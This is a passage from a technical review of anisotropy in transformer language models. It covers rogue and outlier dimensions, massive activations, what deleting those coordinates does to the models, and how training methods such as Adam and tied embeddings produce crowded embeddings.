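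Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* that many models use last-layer outlier dimensions to predict frequent tokens. Anisotropy by itself does not necessarily hurt a model. In a comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the two model families with the strongest transfer between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic.

### Agreement with human ratings

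Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether correcting for rogue dimensions makes the cosine a better measure of how similar words are in meaning. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and compared the cosines between these averages with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets.

Standardization worked best, improving the rank correlation with human ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Without it, the last layers seemed to have lost much of the information about word meaning found in the middle layers, and earlier researchers had concluded that last layers specialise in the training task. After standardization, the later layers correlated with the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better.

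The other corrections had mixed results:

- Centering alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.
- Removing the top seven principal components generally helped but left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with poor correlations. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, while no number gave GPT-2's last layer a significant improvement.
- Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped in all layers of all models, though often less than standardization did.

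It is puzzling that component removal fails in GPT-2, because a coordinate with enormous variance should lie very close to one of the top principal directions, and removing those directions should remove the rogue dimensions. Standardization also evens out the hundreds of ordinary coordinates, which may explain some of its advantage. The test is also weak evidence about individual tokens, because each word's vector was an average over hundreds of contexts.

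### Coordinates and directions

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space, since so few coordinates produce it. That conclusion depends on the choice of axes. Applying the same rotation to every vector changes no cosine, but it can spread one large coordinate across all the coordinates. A value of 180 in one coordinate could become about ±6.5 in each of 768. Each coordinate would then supply roughly 0.13% of the average cosine, and the decomposition would show no rogue dimension, even though the angles are the same.

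Engineers use such rotations when storing models in fewer bits, because extreme values make that difficult. *PrefixQuant* (2024) describes a rotation built from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 up to a common scale. Llama-style models normalise a hidden state by dividing it by a multiple of its length. A rotation preserves that length, and the next weight matrix can undo the rotation, so the model's output can stay the same, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains.

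The older models in Timkey and van Schijndel's study use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the model's output. But a rotation that keeps this direction fixed can still spread out a rogue dimension.

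Rotation does not change the length of the mean vector or the covariance spectrum. In those terms, a few directions dominate the cosine, and in these models they happen to lie along coordinate axes. This alignment comes from training, which must favour particular axes, and it is why standardization works so well. If the space were rotated, standardization could fail, as it does for a tilted cloud, while whitening would give the same cosines as before.

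### Rogue dimensions in newer models

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the share of total variance in the highest-variance coordinate of 19 models, using one vector per sentence. The share was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 5.9% in Pythia-410M and 3.2% in Mistral-7B. It was 0.5% or less in most of the models trained specifically to produce sentence embeddings. The same share is more extreme in a model with more coordinates. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so its 15% is over 500 times what the coordinate would have if variance were spread evenly, compared with about 300 times for GPT-2.

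The largest coordinate's share of the variance depends on the choice of axes, but the top principal direction's share gave nearly the same result. Both closely predicted where other measures would match sentence-pair labels better than the cosine. Comparing coordinates by rank raised the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average in the nine models whose largest coordinate held over 1% of the variance, and made no difference in the other ten.

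Parupudi's figures also support the distinction between constant and variable coordinates. E5-large, an embedding model, had an average cosine of 0.70, but its largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance, and it is in the group of models for which the cosine worked as well as any alternative. Mistral-7B had a lower average cosine, 0.47, but is in the group for which the cosine did worse.

Removing the top ten principal directions improved the cosine in all nine affected models, including GPT-2, and raised its mean correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions instead hardly reduced the other measures' advantage over the cosine, so the top directions seem to be responsible for it. The result for GPT-2 differs from Timkey and van Schijndel's, perhaps because Parupudi compared sentences rather than words averaged over many contexts.

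In recent models, tokens at position 0 and full stops can still produce extreme values in a few coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied these values in Llama and Qwen models, including Qwen3. Over 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed at position 0, and so did full stops and newlines in some contexts. In Llama 2 7B, the affected hidden states had cosines close to 1 with each other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly finds that the direction of such a state in Qwen3-4B hardly changes from one input to another.

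Unlike XLNet's coordinate 667, these extreme values occur in only a few tokens and disappear before the output. In Qwen3 8B, they arise in the seventh of 36 layers, and the last two layers cancel them. Researchers could miss them by studying only the last layer, but would encounter them in the middle layers, where probes and steering vectors are commonly used.

The same pattern occurs outside text. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found coordinates with disproportionately large means in the speech model wav2vec2, where random pairs had an average cosine of 0.46. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) explains, much as in the XLNet example, why certain tokens in image models look alike across different images.

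None of these newer studies repeats the full test of deleting coordinates and correlating the cosines of random token pairs. They show that extreme coordinates persist, but not that one coordinate accounts for 99% of the average cosine in any current model.

A single token with an extreme hidden state can dominate an average over tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of each word's tokens and got cosines of about 1.000 for practically any two words in left-to-right models. The first token dominated these averages, so the study had to exclude it. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), Gemma-3-12b scored above a reference value when the analysis averaged over all tokens, but well below it when the analysis used only the second token or scaled every hidden state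 to the same length before averaging.

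## What happens when outlier coordinates are removed

Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had little influence on predictions. Other researchers have set similar coordinates to zero and badly damaged the model. These findings are compatible because the experiments removed different numbers of coordinates from different layers and measured the damage differently.

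### Damage to BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outlier dimensions in model weights rather than hidden states. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm step, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They selected coordinates whose factor and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Setting their factors and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters and makes both coordinates zero in every layer's output.

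BERT's loss at guessing masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas removing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. (Kovaleva and colleagues attribute this near-fourfold increase to 24 parameters, but their own table gives it for 48. With 24, the loss was 5.23.)

BERT could largely adapt to losing the two coordinates if they were removed before fine-tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when the coordinates were removed before fine-tuning, compared with 27.9 points when they were removed afterward. Removing them from the last layer alone did not disrupt the model, but the damage grew as the removal extended to earlier layers.

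In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated the damage that removing outlier coordinates does to BERT and linked it to word frequency. Input tokens that occurred more often in the training data tended to have larger hidden-state values at these coordinates, though the strength of the link varied by layer. Removing the coordinates also erased a common attention pattern in which most tokens attend to separators and punctuation. After the removal, BERT predicted frequent tokens more often and rare ones less often.

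Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if removing it does unusual damage, so their results can't show that coordinates with extreme weights are generally important. In another BERT model they examined, removing one of the two candidate coordinates had no clear effect by itself.

### Classifying sentences with one coordinate

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) define an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks. Then, instead of removing outlier dimensions, they kept only the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each sentence by whether that coordinate's value was above or below a threshold.

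In GPT-2, this coordinate alone was enough to classify the sentiment of film reviews with 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for the full model. Averaged over the five tasks, GPT-2 scored 79.66 with one coordinate and 81.90 with all of them. BERT's average dropped from 83.58 to 69.43 and RoBERTa's from 88.17 to 71.21. Pythia-410M's score did not drop on one task but was no better than chance on another.

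Rudman and colleagues suggest that the value in a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. Their experiment shows that the coordinate contains enough information to make the decision, but the model might rely on other coordinates that contain the same information. Coordinates with higher variance were also not always more useful. On one task, a classifier using only BERT's highest-variance coordinate lost 22.7% of the full model's accuracy, while one using only the fifth-highest lost 0.56%.

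### Frequent tokens in newer models

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what outlier dimensions do. Macocco and colleagues had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They then ranked all the values in the last layer by absolute size. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value over the passages fell within the top 1%, so it is extreme for at least half of the inputs.

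Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Macocco and colleagues set them all to zero, and in a separate test kept only them:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
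| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

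In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy but made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Predicting common words this often is a poor strategy, but it gets some answers right because "the" or "a" was correct 7.5% of the time.

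The logit formula shows how this works. The logit of token y splits into two sums:

logit(y) = [sum over outlier dimensions i of λᵢ(x)γᵢ(y)] + [sum over all other i of λᵢ(x)γᵢ(y)]

At many outlier dimensions, the unembedding values γᵢ(y) correlate with token frequency across the vocabulary, some positively and some negatively. Because λᵢ(x) is large at these dimensions in most contexts, the first sum, which covers the outlier dimensions, is usually higher for frequent tokens. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the logits of the tokens they favour as the other 5,084 coordinates did.

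A model's predictions depend only on the differences between tokens' logits. In OLMo-2-13B, the outlier dimensions lower the logits of both frequent and rarer tokens, but lower those of frequent tokens less, which makes frequent tokens more likely relative to rarer ones.

Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions continue to favour "the" even when the model predicts a rarer token. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and much less to that of "States", but the other coordinates favour "States" strongly enough to outweigh this. The outlier dimensions therefore act almost like a fixed bonus for frequent tokens. A bonus of 4 relative to a rarer token would multiply the odds of "the" over that token by about 55.

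Three models are exceptions to this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions sum to nearly zero, and removing them has little effect. StableLM-2-12B loses more accuracy than any other model when its outlier dimensions are removed, but its predictions become less varied, so those dimensions must serve a different function.

### Sources of the disagreement

The studies selected and changed coordinates in different ways:

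| Study | Coordinates selected | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Extreme LayerNorm weights in many layers | Set one or more to zero, usually in all layers |
| Puccetti and colleagues | The same, if removal does unusual damage | Set one or two to zero, usually in all layers |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Largest contribution to the average cosine | Set one to zero in one late layer |
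| Rudman and colleagues | Variance at least five times the average | Keep only one |
| Macocco and colleagues | Extreme values for at least half of inputs | Set all to zero in the last layer |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies changed different layers. Kovaleva and colleagues removed two coordinates from every layer of XLNet and raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel removed one from only the last layer, with almost no effect. Removing a coordinate from an early layer alters the input to every later layer, while a change to the last layer can affect only the final dot products.

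The choice of layers can't be the whole explanation, because Macocco and colleagues also changed only the last layer and still lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 17.7 points. However, they removed 38 coordinates at once, and small effects add up when they all favour the same tokens.

The studies also use different outcome measures. Timkey and van Schijndel reported each coordinate's share of the total effect of all 768. If one coordinate had ten times the effect of every other, its share would be only 1.3%, which could seem negligible. Another paper could report the same result as ten times the damage from removing a random coordinate.

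The effect of removing outlier dimensions also depends on the model, and a coordinate's weight in the cosine is a poor guide to its effect on predictions. OPT-13B's four outlier dimensions lie on average 29 standard deviations above the mean absolute value. If the other coordinates are roughly normally distributed, these four account for about half of a typical context embedding's squared length and would weigh heavily in any cosine, yet removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. By the same estimate, Pythia-12B's outlier dimensions account for about 70% of the squared length, and removing them lowers accuracy by 8.7 points.

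Puccetti and colleagues also found that removal made BERT favour frequent tokens more, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues found in newer models. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. The choice of layers seems a better explanation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed the bias vector of the last LayerNorm before the logits, and both BERT and GPT-2 shifted towards rare words. BERT behaves like the newer models when the change comes just before the output. Removing coordinates from every layer probably also disrupts BERT's use of context, leaving it to rely mostly on word frequency. The comparison isn't exact, because Kobayashi and colleagues removed a whole bias vector rather than a few coordinates.

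### Massive activations

The extreme values at first positions and full stops, described in the previous section, are distinct from outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with large values for many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They counted a single value in a hidden state as a massive activation if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 values in a layer. They also found ten outlier dimensions in the model, using a different definition based on size, and none contained a massive activation. Macocco and colleagues also found no massive activations in the last layers of their eight models.

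Setting the four values to zero in the layer where they first appear reduced Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy almost unchanged at 68.94%, which shows that accuracy depends on the values being present but not on their varying with the text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

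| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The harm from deletion ranges from catastrophic to none, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that predicts it.

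Massive activations influence predictions mainly through attention. The tokens that carry them often become attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that the hidden states of these tokens are nearly identical after normalisation, so attention heads can use them as a fixed default target.

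Attention sinks don't require massive activations, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models and replaced the usual normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, perplexity stayed about the same (10.1 against 10.0), and attention sinks became more common. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* presents a mathematical theory in which attention sinks limit how much information ordinary tokens exchange with each other, while massive activations limit the exchange between ordinary tokens and the sink.

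How massive activations arise is less settled. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain them by treating one step of the feed-forward block as nearly linear. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this approximation holds in only a few models, and that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether massive activations appear.

### Deletion and the cosine

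It is tempting to conclude that a coordinate whose deletion ruins a model deserves its large weight in the cosine. But deletion tests whether the model needs the coordinate, while a cosine should reflect how two hidden states differ. For context embeddings, the softmax formula makes the distinction exact. For two contexts x and x′ and two tokens y and y′,

log[P(y | x) / P(y′ | x)] − log[P(y | x′) / P(y′ | x′)] = (λ(x) − λ(x′))ᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y′))

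The left side measures how much more one context favours y over y′ than the other does. A coordinate with the same value in both contexts cancels on the right side, however large it is and however much the model depends on it, but it still contributes to the cosine.

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. One coordinate has a persistently high value at every position. Deleting that coordinate makes the model repeat itself endlessly, whatever the prompt. If the value is as constant as it appears, it does very little to distinguish one hidden state from another.

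Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average value and its variation. Replacing it with its average removes only the variation, which makes the result more informative. Macocco and colleagues only set outlier dimensions to zero, so their accuracy figures don't separate the effect of the average from the effect of the variation. Zeroing random coordinates is also a weak control for size, because zeroing a very large value moves the hidden state much further than zeroing an ordinary one.

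Deletion can also do damage unrelated to the property under study. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examined a direction through which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Removing the direction at every position multiplied Gemma-2-27B's perplexity by 15.4. Removing it everywhere except the first token raised perplexity by only 10% and still eliminated nearly all of the influence. Most of the damage came from disturbing the massive activations at the first token.

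Some outlier dimensions are worth keeping. Rudman and colleagues found a coordinate in fine-tuned GPT-2 that separates positive from negative reviews almost as well as the whole model does, so deleting it before comparing reviews by sentiment could discard useful information.

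## How training produces the crowding

The unembedding vectors and hidden states of a transformer can become crowded for different reasons, and most explanations cover only one of the two. Rare tokens and the optimizer act directly on the unembedding vectors, while self-attention acts on the hidden states. The two sets of vectors also affect each other, especially in models that use the same vectors for input and output.

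### Rare tokens

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) gave an early explanation in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that almost all pairs of its word vectors had positive cosines. In contrast, the vectors of word2vec and the output vectors of a small image classifier were spread around the origin.

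The explanation starts from the loss, −log P(y | x), where y is the token that actually comes next. The gradient of this loss is

- for the correct token's vector γ(y): (P(y | x) − 1) λ(x)
- for any other token's vector γ(y′): P(y′ | x) λ(x)

Training moves each vector against its gradient. The correct token's vector therefore moves towards the context embedding λ(x), and all the others move away from it. If a token makes up one in 100,000 tokens of text, its vector moves towards the context embedding in about one of every 100,000 predictions and away from it in the rest. If the context embeddings share a common direction, the rare tokens' vectors all move the opposite way and end up close together.

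Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a token that never occurs. If some direction has a negative dot product with every context embedding, the loss keeps falling as the token's vector grows without limit along that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the context embeddings, the smallest convex region containing them all, does not contain the origin. Under further assumptions, the best vector for a rare token lies close to the best vector for one that never occurs.

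LayerNorm makes the condition almost certain to hold. Its output is hᵢ = gᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, where gᵢ and bᵢ are the learned scaling factors and biases, and the normalised coordinates zᵢ add up to 0. Dividing by gᵢ and adding up gives

[sum over i of hᵢ / gᵢ] = [sum over i of bᵢ / gᵢ]

The right side is the same for every context, so unless it is exactly 0, all the context embeddings lie in a hyperplane that misses the origin. But the hyperplane could be very close to the origin, which would make the common push weak, so the theorem gives little information about how severe the crowding will be. The derivation also doesn't cover Llama-style normalisation, which neither subtracts the coordinates' average nor adds a bias.

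### Adam's step sizes

The push on a rare token is proportional to its predicted probability, which is usually tiny. Adding up the gradients over the whole vocabulary gives exactly zero, because the probabilities sum to 1. The pull on the correct token balances all the pushes on the others. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, conclude that plain gradient descent cannot move the mean of the unembedding vectors at all. (This is as expected, since their mean doesn't affect the predictions or, therefore, the loss.)

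Most language models train with Adam, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. Parameters with small gradients therefore take relatively large steps. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, plain gradient descent moves their vectors by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 times λ(x), scaled by the learning rate. These moves sum to zero, so the mean of the vectors stays the same. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient coordinate. Where a coordinate of λ(x) is positive, the three vectors move by +1, −1 and −1 times the learning rate, and the mean shifts away from λ(x).

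In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured, a token's average squared gradient was roughly proportional to its frequency. So for the same gradient, a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets an update about 100 times larger.

Coupled Adam modifies the Adam optimizer by replacing each token's average squared gradient with the average over the vocabulary, so the tokens' updates cancel again. In a GPT-2-like model with 125 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, this cut the length of the mean embedding from 82% of the average vector length to 3%. If the vectors have similar lengths, this means their average cosine fell from about 0.67 to nearly 0. The mean moved closer to the origin in all 13 combinations of model size and data size tested.

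This is good causal evidence because the paired models differed only in how the optimizer scaled the embedding updates. But it concerns the embedding vectors and doesn't show how much of the crowding among hidden states has the same cause.

### Tied embeddings

Many models, including GPT-2, tie their embeddings, so a token's unembedding vector is also its starting vector in the first layer. The drift therefore gives every token's input vector a common component, through which the mean of the unembedding vectors can affect predictions.

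Tied vectors also receive gradients from their role as inputs. Only tokens that occur in the text receive these gradients, which need not cancel, so the mean vector can move even under plain gradient descent. With Coupled Adam, the length of the mean vector still reached 14% of the average vector length in a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying caused this remaining shift but did not test this.

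Untying the embeddings would keep the drift out of the input embeddings but would not stop Adam from shifting the unembedding vectors. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy of the large Pythia models to untied embeddings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Pythia models are untied too.

Machina and Mercer also tracked isotropy and anisotropy during training, and found that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories predicted. The large Pythia models have the proposed causes of crowding (rare tokens, a softmax output, self-attention and training with Adam), yet training adjusts their final LayerNorm in a way that favours isotropy. A LayerNorm could do this because its bias can cancel a common offset and its scaling factors can shrink coordinates with a large variance. The proposed causes may still push models towards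 crowding, but none of them makes it inevitable.

### Self-attention

Crowding also appears in models without a word vocabulary, so rare words are unlikely to be its only cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* tested four designs that build their representations from characters or bytes, and all had a high average cosine in at least one layer. Those that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more crowded. Some bytes are rare too, so the byte models are not a perfectly clean test. The speech results are stronger evidence, since every layer of every speech model had an average cosine of at least 0.2.

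Image models give mixed evidence that self-attention causes crowding. Most convolutional networks were isotropic and several transformers were not, but two image transformers, MiT and ViT, had low average cosines, so self-attention alone doesn't guarantee crowding.

The proposed mechanism involves how attention heads weight tokens. Each head turns every hidden state into a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score, and a softmax over the scores determines how much attention each token receives. Sharp attention, which concentrates on a few tokens, requires large differences between scores.

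In one experiment, a common vector was added to random inputs of an untrained BERT layer, and attention became sharper as the vector grew. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the vector's size. A second experiment followed a BERT model through its training checkpoints. In almost all heads, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. The paper suggests that training favours sharp attention and that this drift helps produce it.

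Part of this argument fails on closer inspection. Let q̄ and k̄ be the average query and key, and q′ and k′ the deviations from them. The score is

q · k = q · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

For a given query, the first term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The growing product of q̄ and k̄ therefore cannot sharpen attention, although the paper presents it as helping to do so. The second term can sharpen attention because it raises the scores of certain keys for every query, much as in an attention sink. Drift in the queries could therefore be useful to the model, even though drift in the keys has no direct effect on attention.

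The paper also reports that the average cosine does not always track the length of the mean hidden state across layers, and concludes that drift cannot explain all the anisotropy. But the average cosine between random pairs depends on the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1, whereas the length of the unscaled mean also varies with the length of the hidden states. A weak correlation between the two therefore doesn't rule out a common offset.

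### Crowding before training

Liu and colleagues examined checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The tendency of cosines within a text to rise from layer to layer was strongest before training, weakened as training went on, and finally reversed. Earlier mathematical work had shown that tokens in an idealised transformer with random attention weights cluster towards a single point as the number of layers grows. So, at least in this model, the architecture produced the tendency and training counteracted it.

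The embedding vectors show the opposite trend. In the 125-million-parameter models trained with standard Adam, the length of the mean vector was 1.10 after 5 billion tokens, 1.58 after 10 billion and 2.14 after 20 billion. The two results are compatible because they describe different clouds of vectors, and because Liu and colleagues measured the trend across layers rather than the size of the cosines. An explanation of one cloud therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

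### Directions with large gradients

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes that training reinforces whichever directions already dominate. For ten models, the paper collected hidden states for selected tokens from checkpoints in the first 30% of training and found the few directions along which these states varied most. It then compared the "gradient energy" (the squared size of the gradient of a layer's weights along a direction) of these dominant directions with that of an equal number of directions at right angles to them.

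The dominant directions usually had far more energy. At the middle layer, the energy ratio fell from 59 early in training to 22 late in training for OLMo-1B, and from 21 to 2.3 for EuroBERT-610m. It rose from 66 to 337 for the French model moderncamembert-base. In the proposed feedback loop, large gradients strengthen the weights along the dominant directions, the model's outputs come to depend more on those directions, and later gradients are again larger along them.

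A high ratio is weak evidence for this loop, because we would expect one even without the loop. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum of products, each of an input vector and an error signal from the output. Even if the error signals were unrelated to the inputs, the gradient's energy along a direction would be proportional to the inputs' variance along it. Directions chosen for their high variance would therefore have high energy in almost any network. The paper also compared them with random directions, but drew these from outside the dominant ones, so they would be expected to have less energy anyway.

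In a second test, removing the dominant directions usually made the gradients more isotropic than removing other directions did. This result is about gradients, not hidden states, and neither test shows that the updates make the hidden states more anisotropic.

### Why single coordinates stand out

Rotating the hidden states and the weight matrices together leaves the outputs of matrix multiplication unchanged, and plain gradient descent would train the rotated matrices in the same way. Rogue dimensions lie along the coordinate axes, so something else in training must favour those axes.

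LayerNorm breaks this symmetry because it has a separate scaling factor gᵢ and bias bᵢ for each coordinate. A large bᵢ shifts coordinate i by the same large amount in every hidden state, and a large gᵢ increases its variance. The scaling factors cannot stretch the space along a diagonal direction in the same way. The coordinates whose removal damaged BERT had extreme scaling factors and biases. Llama-style normalisation keeps only the scaling factors.

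The direction of Adam's step also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (10, 0.1). Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, so it runs diagonally even though the gradient lies almost along the first axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the same gradient about (7.0, 7.1). Adam again changes both coordinates equally, but the step now runs along the old first axis. Plain gradient descent would move directly against the gradient in either case.

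Both components can therefore favour particular coordinates. The equations alone don't reveal how much each contributes to the rogue dimensions of real models.

### Reducing anisotropy during training

If crowding harms a model, training methods that reduce it should improve the model's performance. Several studies report gains, most of them modest:

| Change to training | Model | Measure | Without | With |
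|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on cosines between word vectors | Translation transformer, English to German | BLEU (higher is better) | 27.30 | 28.38 |
| Penalty on cosines between word vectors | Recurrent language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Coupled Adam | 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Loss (lower is better) | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.6B parameters, 52B tokens | Loss | 2.257 | 2.273 |
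| Coupled Adam | 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Loss | 2.131 | 2.129 |
| Dispersion loss, further training | GPT-2 | Average of ten tests (higher is better) | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| Dispersion loss, further training | Qwen3-1.7B | Average of ten tests | 54.57 | 55.68 |
| Dispersion loss, training from scratch | Qwen3-0.6B | Average of ten tests | 34.84 | 36.01 |

Gao and colleagues introduced the cosine penalty. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to the squared length of the sum of all the word vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it penalizes a common offset but not unequal variances. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, applied the same penalty to last-layer hidden states and confirmed that it changed the states' mean but not how isotropic their covariance was.

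Coupled Adam improved the embedding geometry much more reliably than it improved the model's loss. In the 125-million-parameter model, the correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57, while the loss fell by 2%. In the largest models, the loss was slightly worse at 52 billion tokens and better by only 0.002 at 210 billion, with one training run for each setting. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the worse result to larger batches, which meant fewer optimization steps for the same amount of text.

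They also varied the learning rate of the embedding vectors over a 32-fold range. As the learning rate rose, Mu and Viswanath's isotropy ratio, which is 1 for a perfectly even cloud, fell from 0.97 to 0.01. The loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99, and the correlation between cosines and human ratings stayed between 0.55 and 0.58. So a standard measure of isotropy can change drastically while the model and its cosines remain about as good as before. Part of the drop in the ratio probably came from longer vectors, since the ratio depends on length as well as direction.

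The dispersion loss of Liu and colleagues acts on hidden states. For all pairs of tokens i and j in a text, it adds to the ordinary loss a multiple of

log [sum over pairs i ≠ j of exp(−θᵢⱼ / π)]

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between their hidden states, so wider angles lower the loss. Further training on 200 million tokens with this term spread out GPT-2's hidden states, whereas the same training without it hardly changed them. The gains on the ten tests held up across three random seeds. But periodically resetting the input embeddings, a method developed for another purpose, brought GPT-2 to 35.36, and the difference from the dispersion loss was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the training in a useful way rather than from the wider angles.

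The gain from training Qwen3-0.6B from scratch is less certain. Four of the ten scores fell. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 7.4 points, and without it the average gain would be 0.5 points instead of 1.17. On eight of the tests, every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that each test used 200 questions. If so, a single score would have a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points, and much of the average gain could be due to chance.

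Rudman and Eickhoff obtained the opposite result with I-STAR, a penalty based on the covariance matrix that can raise or lower isotropy during fine-tuning. It uses a version of IsoScore that corrects for small samples by combining each batch's covariance with an estimate from 250,000 token vectors. Across three language models and nine tasks, lowering isotropy improved performance in most cases, and raising it hurt performance in nearly all. They connect this with earlier evidence that networks generalise better when they compress data into fewer dimensions.

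The two results are compatible. The dispersion loss penalises small angles between embeddings, which occur when the mean is far from the origin, while I-STAR changes how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A model could benefit from both a mean closer to the origin and more concentrated variance. Fine-tuning for a single task may also need fewer directions than predicting text in general.

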